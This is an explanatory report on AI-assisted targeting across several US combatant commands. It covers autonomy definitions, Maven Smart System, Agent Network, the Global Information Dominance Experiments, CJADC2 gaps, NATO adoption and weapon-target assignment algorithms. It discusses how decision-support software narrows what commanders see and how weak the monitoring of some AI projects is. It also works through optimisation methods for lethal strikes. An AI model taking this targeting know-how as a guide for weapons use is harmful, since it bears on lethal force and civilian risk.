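# AI-coordinated weapons across several combat theatres and the risks of machine-speed response

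## What is meant by machine speed and by several combat zones

For decades, armed forces have used computers to track targets and aim weapons. AI-coordinated weapons extend this practice by using software to combine reports from satellites, drones, radars and ships, estimate which objects are targets, and propose or assign a weapon for each. The sensor and the weapon can belong to different units and be in different parts of the world. Militaries building such systems, most openly the United States, hope to respond to a threat in one region with a weapon based in another, within minutes or seconds. Critics worry that the people responsible might be unable to keep up with fighting at that pace across several regions at once.

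"Machine speed" is a loose term, most usefully defined as a pace at which software completes a step faster than a person could examine it. This definition is relative and doesn't set a fixed number of seconds. For example, if a program lists 500 possible targets in ten minutes and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 42 hours. The program is therefore working at machine speed, even though ten minutes is slow for a computer.

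### Theatres and commands

A theatre, or combat zone, is a region in which armed forces fight a war under one commander. In the American system, that commander leads a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services. US Africa Command's *What is a Combatant Command?* lists six regional commands, which cover Africa, Europe, the Indo-Pacific, the Middle East, North America, and South and Central America. Others do one kind of work worldwide, such as special operations. There are 11 commands in all, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report on a plan to add another.

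The Army, Navy and other services train and equip forces and provide them to the combatant commands, which conduct operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on command and control of the US military explains that, by law, the line of authority runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander. Two regional commanders therefore have no common superior below the Secretary. If a drone in the Middle East spots a missile launcher and the best-placed weapon is on a ship under European Command, the commander in the Middle East cannot simply order that ship to fire. Someone has to decide, beforehand or at the time, which command supports the other.

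Command and control means the people, procedures and networks through which commanders direct forces. It includes radio links, computers, staff officers, standing orders and limits on who may approve what. Those limits stay the same when the network gets faster, unless someone rewrites them.

### One strike in six steps

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. In American doctrine, the six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An ordinary strike on a truck-mounted missile launcher would go through them roughly as follows.

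A drone's radar picks up a large vehicle near a tree line (find). Analysts compare the radar return with other images, conclude that the vehicle is a launcher, and work out its coordinates (fix). The launcher drives off, so operators keep a sensor on it and pass the job to a second drone when the first runs low on fuel (track). The next step, target, involves most of the paperwork. Staff choose a weapon that can arrive in time, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may fire), and confirm that no friendly aircraft is in the way. A commander with the necessary authority then approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, a crew fires (engage). Finally, someone checks what the weapon hit and whether the launcher still works (assess), and the chain may start again.

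Software can help at each of these steps. A program that recognises launchers in radar images speeds up the first two. A program that matches weapons to targets speeds up the fourth, and it can involve a second theatre because it can search every ship and battery on the network, where a human planner might search only those nearby. Both programs can change how much time the commander has and which options the commander sees, even if neither fires a weapon.

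### Who selects the target

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. The launcher-recognising program above and the program that suggests a missile are both examples. Watson points out in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that such software still shapes the decision, because it filters which signals and targets the commander sees.

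The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, provides the standard American definitions for the weapons themselves. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, suggest which to engage first, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has selected is semi-autonomous, even though nobody guides it after launch.

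An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon described as "autonomous" in an American document may therefore still be one that an operator can stop.

Public debate uses a different vocabulary, based on a person's place in a decision loop. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches the two vocabularies. With a human "in the loop", the weapon is semi-autonomous and a person must choose the target or group of targets. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts unless a person halts it. With a human "out of the loop", it runs without such supervision. The match is rough because the label depends on how a weapon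 is used as well as on what it can do, so one machine can fit more than one label. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop.

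The term "specific target group" is unclear in a way that matters for strikes between theatres. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A hypothetical case in Just Security has a brigade launch a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, and who would answer for a mistake. The problem is worse when a weapon comes from another theatre, because it usually spends longer in flight and so more time passes between the human decision and its arrival.

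The directive's definitions are also weak on software. The directive covers weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it is usually read as excluding a program that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this reading overlooks programs that direct many drones and missiles at once, where the choice will soon be made. It proposes counting any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but no revised text was public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

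### Three speeds

Claims about fast warfare often run together three different things: the speed of analysis (how long it takes to turn sensor data into an identified target and a proposed weapon), the speed of decision (how long the responsible person takes to approve or refuse) and the speed of the weapon (how long it takes to arrive). When the steps follow one another, the time from first detection to impact is their sum:

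total time = analysis + decision + flight

A hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, shows how much the three can differ. At that speed it covers 1,000 kilometres in about eleven minutes, but its use still depends on targeting cycles, command authorities and rules of engagement, as Watson notes. If analysts need two hours to identify the launcher and the commander needs half an hour to approve the strike (both figures are invented for the example), the total is 161 minutes, and doubling the missile's speed would save less than six minutes.

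If software cuts the analysis from two hours to one minute, the total falls to 42 minutes. The commander's half hour then takes up more than two-thirds of the total, up from less than a fifth. The commander has the same authority as before but is now the slowest part of the system, so anyone who wants the next large saving will look for it there. This is the main reason advisory software, which does not fire weapons, belongs in a discussion of machine-speed response.

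A defender has to respond before the incoming weapon arrives. A sea-skimming missile travelling at 300 metres a second reaches a ship about 83 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it at 25 kilometres. Analysis, decision and the interceptor's flight must all fit within that time, so a human approval that takes half an hour would come too late. An attack on a launcher in another theatre rarely has a deadline of this kind, though the launcher may drive away. Sound arguments for letting the ship fire automatically therefore do not justify automatic attacks on the launcher without further reasons.

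### How the idea grew

The hope of winning through faster information is older than current AI. In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out "network-centric warfare" in the US Naval Institute's journal, basing their model partly on retailers that had linked their tills to their suppliers. They argued that forces sharing one picture of the battlefield could act faster and coordinate themselves with fewer orders from above. People would still make the decisions, using information the network gave them sooner.

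In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, went further and predicted "hyperwar", conflict in which machines make nearly all the decisions between observing and acting. That year the American analyst Elsa Kania reported that some Chinese military writers expected a "battlefield singularity", when combat would become too fast for human thought to keep up. Neither forecast described a system in service. Chinese doctrine has since adopted the broader term "intelligentized warfare". According to Watson, it centres on AI in command systems, data processing and planning more than on autonomous weapons, and the aim is to act before an opponent can organise a response.

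Since 2019, the United States has planned to connect every sensor to every shooter, as the plan's slogan puts it. The Pentagon called the plan Joint All-Domain Command and Control and later added "Combined" to refer to allies, hence the abbreviation CJADC2. It extended the older idea so that a sensor in one service or region should be able to supply data to a weapon in any other. It is hard to tell how much of this is a working system and how much is an aspiration. CSIS complains that official descriptions call it "a concept, architecture, and approach" and offer no single clear definition.

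### What exists in late 2026

Advisory software is in daily use. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which helps staff in several combatant commands find targets and choose weapons. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026. More than 300 AI projects are under development in the Pentagon, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which reports on a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The auditors questioned officials from ten of these projects, which identify targets automatically, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions, among other tasks. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the finding is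 a warning about poor habits but doesn't show how common they are across the Pentagon's AI projects.

Local defences that can fire on their own have also existed for decades. Guns and missile batteries that protect ships and bases have automatic modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle shot by shot. The American directive makes special provision for these defences if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects such as missiles or drones, not people. The provision also covers "networked defense", in which the weapon is not at the base it protects. It sets no maximum distance, but its stated purpose is local defence, and reading it as permission to fire from one theatre into another would stretch the wording.

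No public account describes a system that detects a target in one theatre and fires a weapon from another without a person's approval. Such a system could be secret, so the lack of public accounts is only limited evidence that none exists. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security knows of no report that the country has authorised offensive ones for use, but also of no official statement that it has not. The state of the equipment is better evidence. According to CSIS, the American services are still building separate command systems and struggling to make them exchange data, and autonomous decisions across the full kill chain are still in the future. Even in Ukraine, where both sides use drones in huge numbers, a strike by one small piloted drone typically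 takes three to six people. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator, which would make it autonomous by the American definition, but it operates as a single weapon on one front.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, does not yet change this. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operation. Congress must also authorise a new combatant command in law, although the memo allows the Secretary to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems for the whole force, and its wording does not mention automatic fire between theatres.

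## How sensors, software and weapons are linked across theatres

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of software used from the first sighting of a target through to the strike. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Project Maven also includes other work, such as programs that recognise vehicles in images. Staff use the Smart System to view the results and act on them, and officials and journalists usually mean this platform when they say "Maven".

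### From the sensor to the order

Drones, satellites and ground radars supply images and video, antennas pick up radio signals, and intelligence agencies add written reports. There has long been too much for people to examine. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon's own sensors collect far more.

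The material also arrives in different formats and on separate networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Defense Command and Control* (2025), calls the older way of combining it the "swivel chair" method, because analysts turn from one screen to another and type what they see into another system. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven combines the sources automatically. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

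Engineers use the term "fusion" for combining data from different sensors. Suppose a radar satellite records a large metal object near a tree line, a drone films a truck 200 metres away three minutes later, and an antenna picks up a military radio nearby. Fusion software compares positions, times and types to estimate whether the three reports come from one object or several. If the reports match well enough, an officer sees a single missile launcher backed by three pieces of evidence. If the radio belonged to another vehicle, the evidence looks stronger to the officer than it is.

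Computer vision programs search the images first. Engineers train them on labelled pictures of launchers, tanks and other objects, and Maven draws a yellow box around each likely target in a satellite image or live drone video. Analysts are still responsible for confirming or correcting the labels. The results appear on a shared live map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations.

An officer who selects the launcher on the map can then look for ways to strike it. Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons in the area and ranks them by how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. This matching is mathematically difficult, and the software doesn't always get it right. In 2025 the US Air Force tested several AI programs for the same task in Las Vegas. In *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*, Blumenstein (2025) quotes Major General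 Bob Claude as saying that some of the options they generated were viable and some were not. Claude expected the mix to improve with more time for coding and testing but gave no figures.

The user can order the chosen strike from the same screen and then watch the result through drones or satellites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those handovers took time and staff, but each also gave someone another chance to notice a mistake. A headquarters that removes them has to decide who will check the target instead.

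CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour or judgement. Its account draws on public demonstrations, interviews and Palantir's own documents. These are good evidence of what the software can do but weaker evidence of the quality of the resulting decisions, and CSIS gives no error rates for those decisions.

### What language models add

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are a newer part of Maven. After computer vision has labelled launchers in pictures, an officer can use a language model to ask in ordinary words which ones have moved since yesterday and which ships could reach them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an opponent's intentions and develop possible responses. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands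 of computer vision detections.

Much of the work is routine. Forces use Maven to process about six million pages of text a day, according to defence officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). One Palantir tool answers questions about documents that users upload, and another lets staff build assistants that search their organisation's data. A third helps officials work out what they may lawfully share with allies, which is normally slow.

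US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for all the other commands, built about 33 such tools in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. One of them summarises the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five hours of staff time. These figures come from one official's interview with DefenseScoop, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The same official said that about half of the tools were still in use.

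An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both numbers without giving a baseline or measurement method, so they should be treated as one insider's estimate. Palantir's demonstrations also call for caution. A well-known 2023 video, in which an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces and then carries out parts of the plan it proposes, showed features that Palantir planned to build. By March 2026 the company was showing detections from drone sensors entering Maven and an AI assistant recommending next steps, which is closer to a working product but still a demonstration.

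The models are another dependency. Anthropic's Claude has powered these features on classified networks. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed the terms of Claude's use, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch to a replacement.

### What makes the system cross-theatre

A headquarters could do all of this with its own drones and aircraft. Maven becomes a link between theatres when several headquarters use it and share their data with one another.

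The first condition is now largely in place. All the combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A senior official said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands, including the reserves, on any network they are authorised to use. Before that, only certain Marine commands had a licence, and only on one secret network. The user count may overstate how many people rely on Maven for daily work, and nobody has published how many users handle targets.

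Shared data is harder to observe from outside, but there are examples. Data feeds that Transportation Command built in Maven appear directly on the dashboard of Central Command's commander, replacing slides and emails. If a tanker aircraft is late leaving Europe, planners in the Middle East can see the delay without asking. Craig Martell, then head of the Pentagon's AI office, made the general case for sharing data in Defense News (2023), arguing that in a fight in the Indo-Pacific, Africa Command or Central Command might hold information that the commander there needs.

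In the launcher example, the best-placed weapon might be on a ship under European Command. With shared data, staff at both headquarters could see the launcher and the ship on the same map, and the software could rank the ship's missile above an aircraft that is closer but short of fuel. This part might take seconds. But one commander could not use the other's ship without an order from the Secretary of Defense or an arrangement he had approved beforehand.

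Maven is part of CJADC2, the wider American effort to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. In October 2024 the team coordinating it listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. They include tracking targets continuously across domains, generating possible courses of action and selecting the best, and managing authorities such as the rules of engagement. Managing authorities would matter most between theatres, because software could then show immediately who may approve what. GAO describes the functions as requirements for future systems, and they are still some way from being in service.

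#### The Joint Fires Network

The Joint Fires Network, which began as a prototype for US Indo-Pacific Command, gives planners a shared picture of targets, along with programs for planning and carrying out strikes. Its common data layer stores each strike task as an object in one standard form, so a Navy ship and an Air Force bomber can work from the same entry without anyone translating messages between them.

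The Air Force describes the aim as "true machine-to-machine targeting and fire control". When machines pass a target's coordinates directly to a weapon, nobody has to retype them between the order and the launch, but a person may still have given the order, so the phrase can suggest more automation than it means. In Blumenstein's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (2026), the network's manager, Colonel Alex Constantine, described it as a tool that planners and lower headquarters "use to collaboratively plan and execute fires".

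The network joins services and allies within one large theatre more clearly than it joins theatres to one another. An Air Force office took it over on 1 October 2025 to turn the prototype into a permanent programme. If other commands adopt it, target data entered in one region could reach a weapon crew in another in a form they can use immediately. No public source describes a strike carried out this way.

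#### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced Agent Network, which it is developing with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task for its user, such as searching a set of databases on a schedule and reporting what has changed. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds".

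With Maven alone, an officer usually starts by looking at the map or asking a question. AI agents would search continuously, so a commander might first learn of a launcher from a message that already lists three ways to destroy it.

The Pentagon states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By the American definitions, this makes it a decision-support system, and no public evidence contradicts the statement. But the agents would still choose which findings the commander sees. If they find 50 vehicles and present four, the commander decides about those four and probably never considers the other 46. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing during development and fielding, but it has published no results.

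Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several doubts about these tools. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text, it handles, so it will make errors on tasks that need more, however good its training. The argument is sound for a model working alone on a hard enough problem, but it doesn't show that scanning reports for missile launchers is that hard. Agents can also hand difficult calculations to ordinary software. A Pentagon intelligence security official who is not directly involved in the project raised a more practical worry. Many offices are building their own agents, and the official expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

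### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The most direct trials of cooperation between theatres are the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). US Northern Command, which defends North America, began them in December 2020 with a digital table-top exercise. Staff from five combatant commands tested AI-generated alerts that would warn several commands at once about a major opponent's movements.

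The second experiment, on 22 and 23 March 2021, brought in leaders from all 11 combatant commands. They faced a worldwide scenario with two competitors almost as strong as the United States. Their three decision aids, Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, used machine learning to get information quickly to people at every level, from the field to the most senior headquarters. U.S. Northern Command (2021) paired the experiment with a live flying exercise so participants could react to real aircraft as well as imaginary ones. General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, called it "monumental" to have all the commands working in one shared environment for the first time.

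A commander in this scenario would want such tools because there are strong opponents in two regions, and a tanker aircraft or missile battery sent to one is unavailable in the other. Someone has to weigh both regions' needs together, and a headquarters that sees only its own region cannot.

The next experiment, in July 2021, again included 11 commands and focused on threats to supply routes, such as a challenge to the use of the Panama Canal. It produced the best-known result. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* reports that AI cut the commander's decision cycle "from days to minutes in some instances".

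In VanHerck's example, software counts the cars in a particular car park over time and learns what is normal. When the number changes sharply, it sends an alert, and staff point another sensor at the place. In the past an analyst might not have looked at the satellite image for days, but the software examines it within minutes. This greatly reduces the time it takes to notice a change, but it doesn't show that a commander can decide what the change means, or how to respond, any faster than before.

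VanHerck gave reporters no baseline, number of trials or false-alarm rate. He stressed that "machines aren't making decisions" and that everything depended on secure and reliable networks.

The Pentagon's AI office revived the experiments in 2023 after a gap of some months. Martell promised to measure whether each change made the work faster or more accurate, which would have improved on the earlier claims. GAO counted 12 experiments by April 2025, held about every three months on operational networks with live data. Some dealt with sharing data between commands, and others with finding and striking targets across services or with links to allies.

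One experiment joined two large data systems so that planners at Central Command could see supply problems while drafting an operation. Several commands have since adopted this approach. Central Command also credited methods from a GIDE event with a tenfold increase in the targets it could identify and act on in a day. GAO attributes this figure to the command and says further successes are classified. Headquarters now use tools from these experiments, which is stronger evidence than public announcements, but the size of the gains rests on officials' statements.

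### What does not work yet

In February 2024 Pentagon officials presented a first usable version of CJADC2 as a signal to China, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (2024). But a GAO audit published 14 months later, which included interviews with officials from all 11 combatant commands, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure progress towards it. Some commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the original promise to connect every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful.

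The commands had been building separate systems. Central Command and European Command each had their own for sharing information with partners, while Northern Command was using its own AI software to anticipate threats. Each system may suit its users, but a target recorded in one doesn't automatically appear in the others. Units that had solved a problem often had no formal way to tell others, so another headquarters might spend months solving it again.

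Some obstacles are mainly matters of policy rather than technology. Staff classify much of the data on forces and targets so highly that it cannot move between networks. GAO heard of one database that is critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain but is marked closed to all foreigners. Missing agreements between allies are another obstacle. Even if the United States shares data with both Australia and Japan, those two cannot join the same network unless they have agreed to share with each other. GAO found nobody working on several of these problems, and CJADC2's leaders told the auditors that solving them was outside their remit.

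The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and part of the third. It has since given Maven a larger role as the common platform. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office and asked for options to place it under a possible CJADC2 programme office. The fiscal 2027 budget request is meant to move the software from "fragmented deployments" to tools shared across the force, according to documents cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. The request includes more than $2 billion for the programme that pays for Maven, up from about $240 million the year before.

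More than $1.5 billion of this would expand access to Maven, so if Congress agrees, most of the extra money will go to one company's product. Replacing a dozen incompatible platforms with one is sensible, but several officials had already told GAO they feared becoming locked in to particular suppliers. A fault in shared software could also affect every theatre at once, which was much less likely when each headquarters had its own.

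The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could make systems less uniform across theatres. Its organisers promised in an October 2026 letter, described by the trade outlet MeriTalk, to let each theatre "build its own mix" of unmanned systems, since the Pacific and Europe need different ones. Varying the drones is reasonable, but every new mix will have to exchange data with the same network. The command still has no permanent head. The Pentagon intends to send the President its choice by 7 January 2027, according to the memo that Vincent obtained.

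### Satellites, cables and computing power

Local radio can sometimes link a drone, a headquarters and a weapon in the same region, but a strike across two regions needs satellites or long cables, and usually a distant data centre. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) warns that links which work perfectly in training may fail when an enemy jams radio frequencies or cuts cables, and that the cloud networks behind them are attractive targets for hackers. If the link fails just after a drone finds a launcher, the crew of a distant ship has only an old position to aim at.

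Trials under realistic conditions are still at an early stage. In early 2026 the US Army passed targeting data from an aircraft at Yuma, Arizona, to an artillery unit about 1,500 kilometres away at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. DVIDS's *CDF 26 Furthers Army Fires Transformation* (2026), an Army account, calls this the first major live proof that the service's new command network can work over vast distances. A related trial in New Mexico dealt with weak and jammed connections. Because the trials were separate, the transfer to Fort Sill provides little evidence of how the network would perform under enemy attack.

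A satellite's owner can also interrupt the service. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, the military service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. The fault hampered Ukraine's interceptor drone missions. American officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave different explanations, so the cause is uncertain, but the military effect was the same as if an enemy had jammed the signal.

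Each side has good reason to attack the other's network first. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* describes disrupting an adversary's command and targeting systems as a critical priority for American commanders, and their opponents probably think the same. An attacker may prefer to corrupt data and leave the link running, because headquarters would notice a dead link, but a false position on a shared map could mislead several of them at once. Watson argues that corrupted data or delayed transmission can paralyse decisions as effectively as destroying ships and aircraft.

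Planners are trying to reduce the dependence. The fiscal 2027 request includes $60 million for a virtual command centre that people with poor connections can open in a browser. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. The Pentagon cannot train AI on secret data in ordinary commercial data centres, so it wants government-owned ones, with computers in the most important theatres and smaller sets in containers near the front. Local computers would let a headquarters keep using its software if it lost contact with home, though without fresh data from other regions.

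### China's counterpart

The Chinese doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare has a goal very similar to the one American officials set for CJADC2. According to Watson, Chinese military analyses emphasise pursuing it through data fusion, automated command and a better understanding of the battlefield.

China has a related concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which Demarest describes as China's own version of the American effort or a countermeasure to it. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe it as using networked data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system of forces, then striking them with several services together. If this is right, the links between American theatres are among the likely targets.

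China divides its forces among five theatre commands, all headquartered inside the country, while American commands are spread across the world. In a war near its coast, much of the data China would need could travel through cables on its own territory, which are harder to jam than satellite links. Chinese forces far out in the Pacific would lose this advantage.

How well China's systems work is largely unknown. Doctrinal writing shows what officers hope to achieve, but China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's audits. Its military does follow the American programme. The armed forces' news site, 中国军网, has published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses the Maven system to advance its intelligent transformation").

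### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that run the alliance's military operations. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) reports that NATO bought the software only six months after defining the requirement. NATO introduced it in an exercise that May and in August trained exercise staff to use it. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the software reached full operational capability and received approval for use on classified networks. NATO may therefore use it in real missions as well as exercises.

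"Full operational capability" means that the system met the headquarters' requirements, not that staff have mastered it. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", and called for care over how data enters and leaves the system.

Sharing a supplier should make it easier for NATO and the United States to cooperate, but it doesn't put them on one network. American officials must still approve what they release to NATO, and not all allies use Maven at home. Germany and France have not introduced it into their armed forces because they worry about depending on an American company. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven and said it was unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database.

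Palantir replied to such worries in October, a week after the Starshield failures. UA.News' *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters* reports that Louis Mosley, the company's head for Britain and Europe, said customers have full control and neither Palantir nor the American government can switch the system off remotely. NATO's version also accepts AI models from several suppliers, including the French company Mistral, so it depends less on any one of them. Exame notes, however, that no independent technical finding supports Palantir's assurance about remote shutdown. Even if the assurance is true, a NATO headquarters would still need the satellites, sensors and intelligence that feed the map, many of which the United States supplies.

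## How software shares weapons between theatres

When two headquarters can see the same targets and weapons on one map, software can look for the best plan for both theatres together. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things such as deliveries and defences, have studied this calculation since the 1950s and call it weapon-target assignment. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard form:

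minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

subject to Σ_j x_ij ≤ W_i for every weapon type i

Here i stands for a type of weapon and j for a target. V_j is the value of target j, on whatever scale the planners choose. The probability that one shot of weapon i destroys target j is p_ij, so 1 − p_ij is the chance that the target survives the shot. W_i is the stock of weapon i. The software sets only x_ij, the whole number of shots of weapon i at target j. Π multiplies the survival chances for all the shots at one target, and Σ in the first line adds up the results for all the targets. The total is the enemy value expected to survive.

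Suppose an enemy missile launcher is assigned a value of 10 and each missile fired at it has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. One missile reduces the launcher's expected value to 3, and a second reduces it to 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The first missile removes 7 and the second only 2.1, so the second can be more useful elsewhere. This calculation holds only if the shots succeed or fail independently. If enemy jamming defeats every missile of that type, the second removes nothing.

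### Five missiles and five targets

Suppose theatre A has four missiles and two targets, while theatre B has one missile and three targets. Every target is worth 10, and every missile hits with probability 0.7, wherever it comes from. If the theatres fight separately, A's commander fires two missiles at each target and B's commander can fire at only one of the three. If software pools the missiles, it aims one at each of the five targets. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that an even spread is best when identical interceptors face identical threats in a single salvo, so no other plan does better here.

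| Expected surviving value | Theatre A | Theatre B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | 1.8 | 23 | 24.8 |
| Pooled | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Pooling cuts the total surviving value by about 40 per cent by moving only two missiles. But it also shifts risk from B to A, where the surviving value more than triples and the chance of destroying both targets falls from 83 per cent to 49 per cent.

The formula adds up the two theatres' losses without regard to who bears them. A government fighting one war in both theatres may want missiles moved to where they are most needed, since moving forces this way is an old duty of high command. A country in theatre A that hosts the missiles may disagree, because its own people would face the extra risk.

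### Finding a good plan quickly

The example is easy to solve by hand because the missiles are identical. When weapons differ, the obvious greedy method, which repeatedly picks the shot that removes the most expected value, can give a poor result. Suppose weapon 1 has a 0.9 chance of destroying target X and 0.8 of destroying Y, while weapon 2 has 0.8 against X and only 0.1 against Y. Both targets are worth 10. The greedy method fires weapon 1 at X, which leaves weapon 2 with a poor shot at Y. The expected surviving value is then 10, compared with 4 if the weapons swapped targets.

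Computers cannot try every plan, because 20 different weapons that can each fire at one of 20 targets allow about 10^26 possible plans. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the general problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete, which means that no known method always finds the best answer without the computing time growing explosively in the worst cases. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987) cited this result as the reason for using shortcuts in software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that the United States planned but never built.

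Exact methods avoid checking most of the plans. One of them, branch and bound, divides the plans into groups and works out the best result that any plan in a group could achieve. If that is worse than the result of a plan already found, it discards the whole group. Ahuja and colleagues used this method to solve problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly. They also found almost optimal plans for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. In seconds, it finds exact solutions to some problems that used to take hours. The worst cases are still hard in theory, but computation is no longer the main obstacle for plans of a realistic size.

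Learned methods do the slow computing in advance, during training. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, trained a neural network on repeated simulated attacks. It performed nearly as well as a conventional solver and was a thousand times faster, taking only a few milliseconds. Speed matters in this scenario because the weapons can see their targets only in the last 8 to 16 seconds of flight. The comparison was possible only for problems small enough for the conventional solver, so larger attacks remain untested. In simulations reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), a learned method reduced average damage by about 22 per cent compared with a hand-written rule. Such a rule can be far from optimal, so this figure gives little idea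 of how close the learned plans came to the best possible ones.

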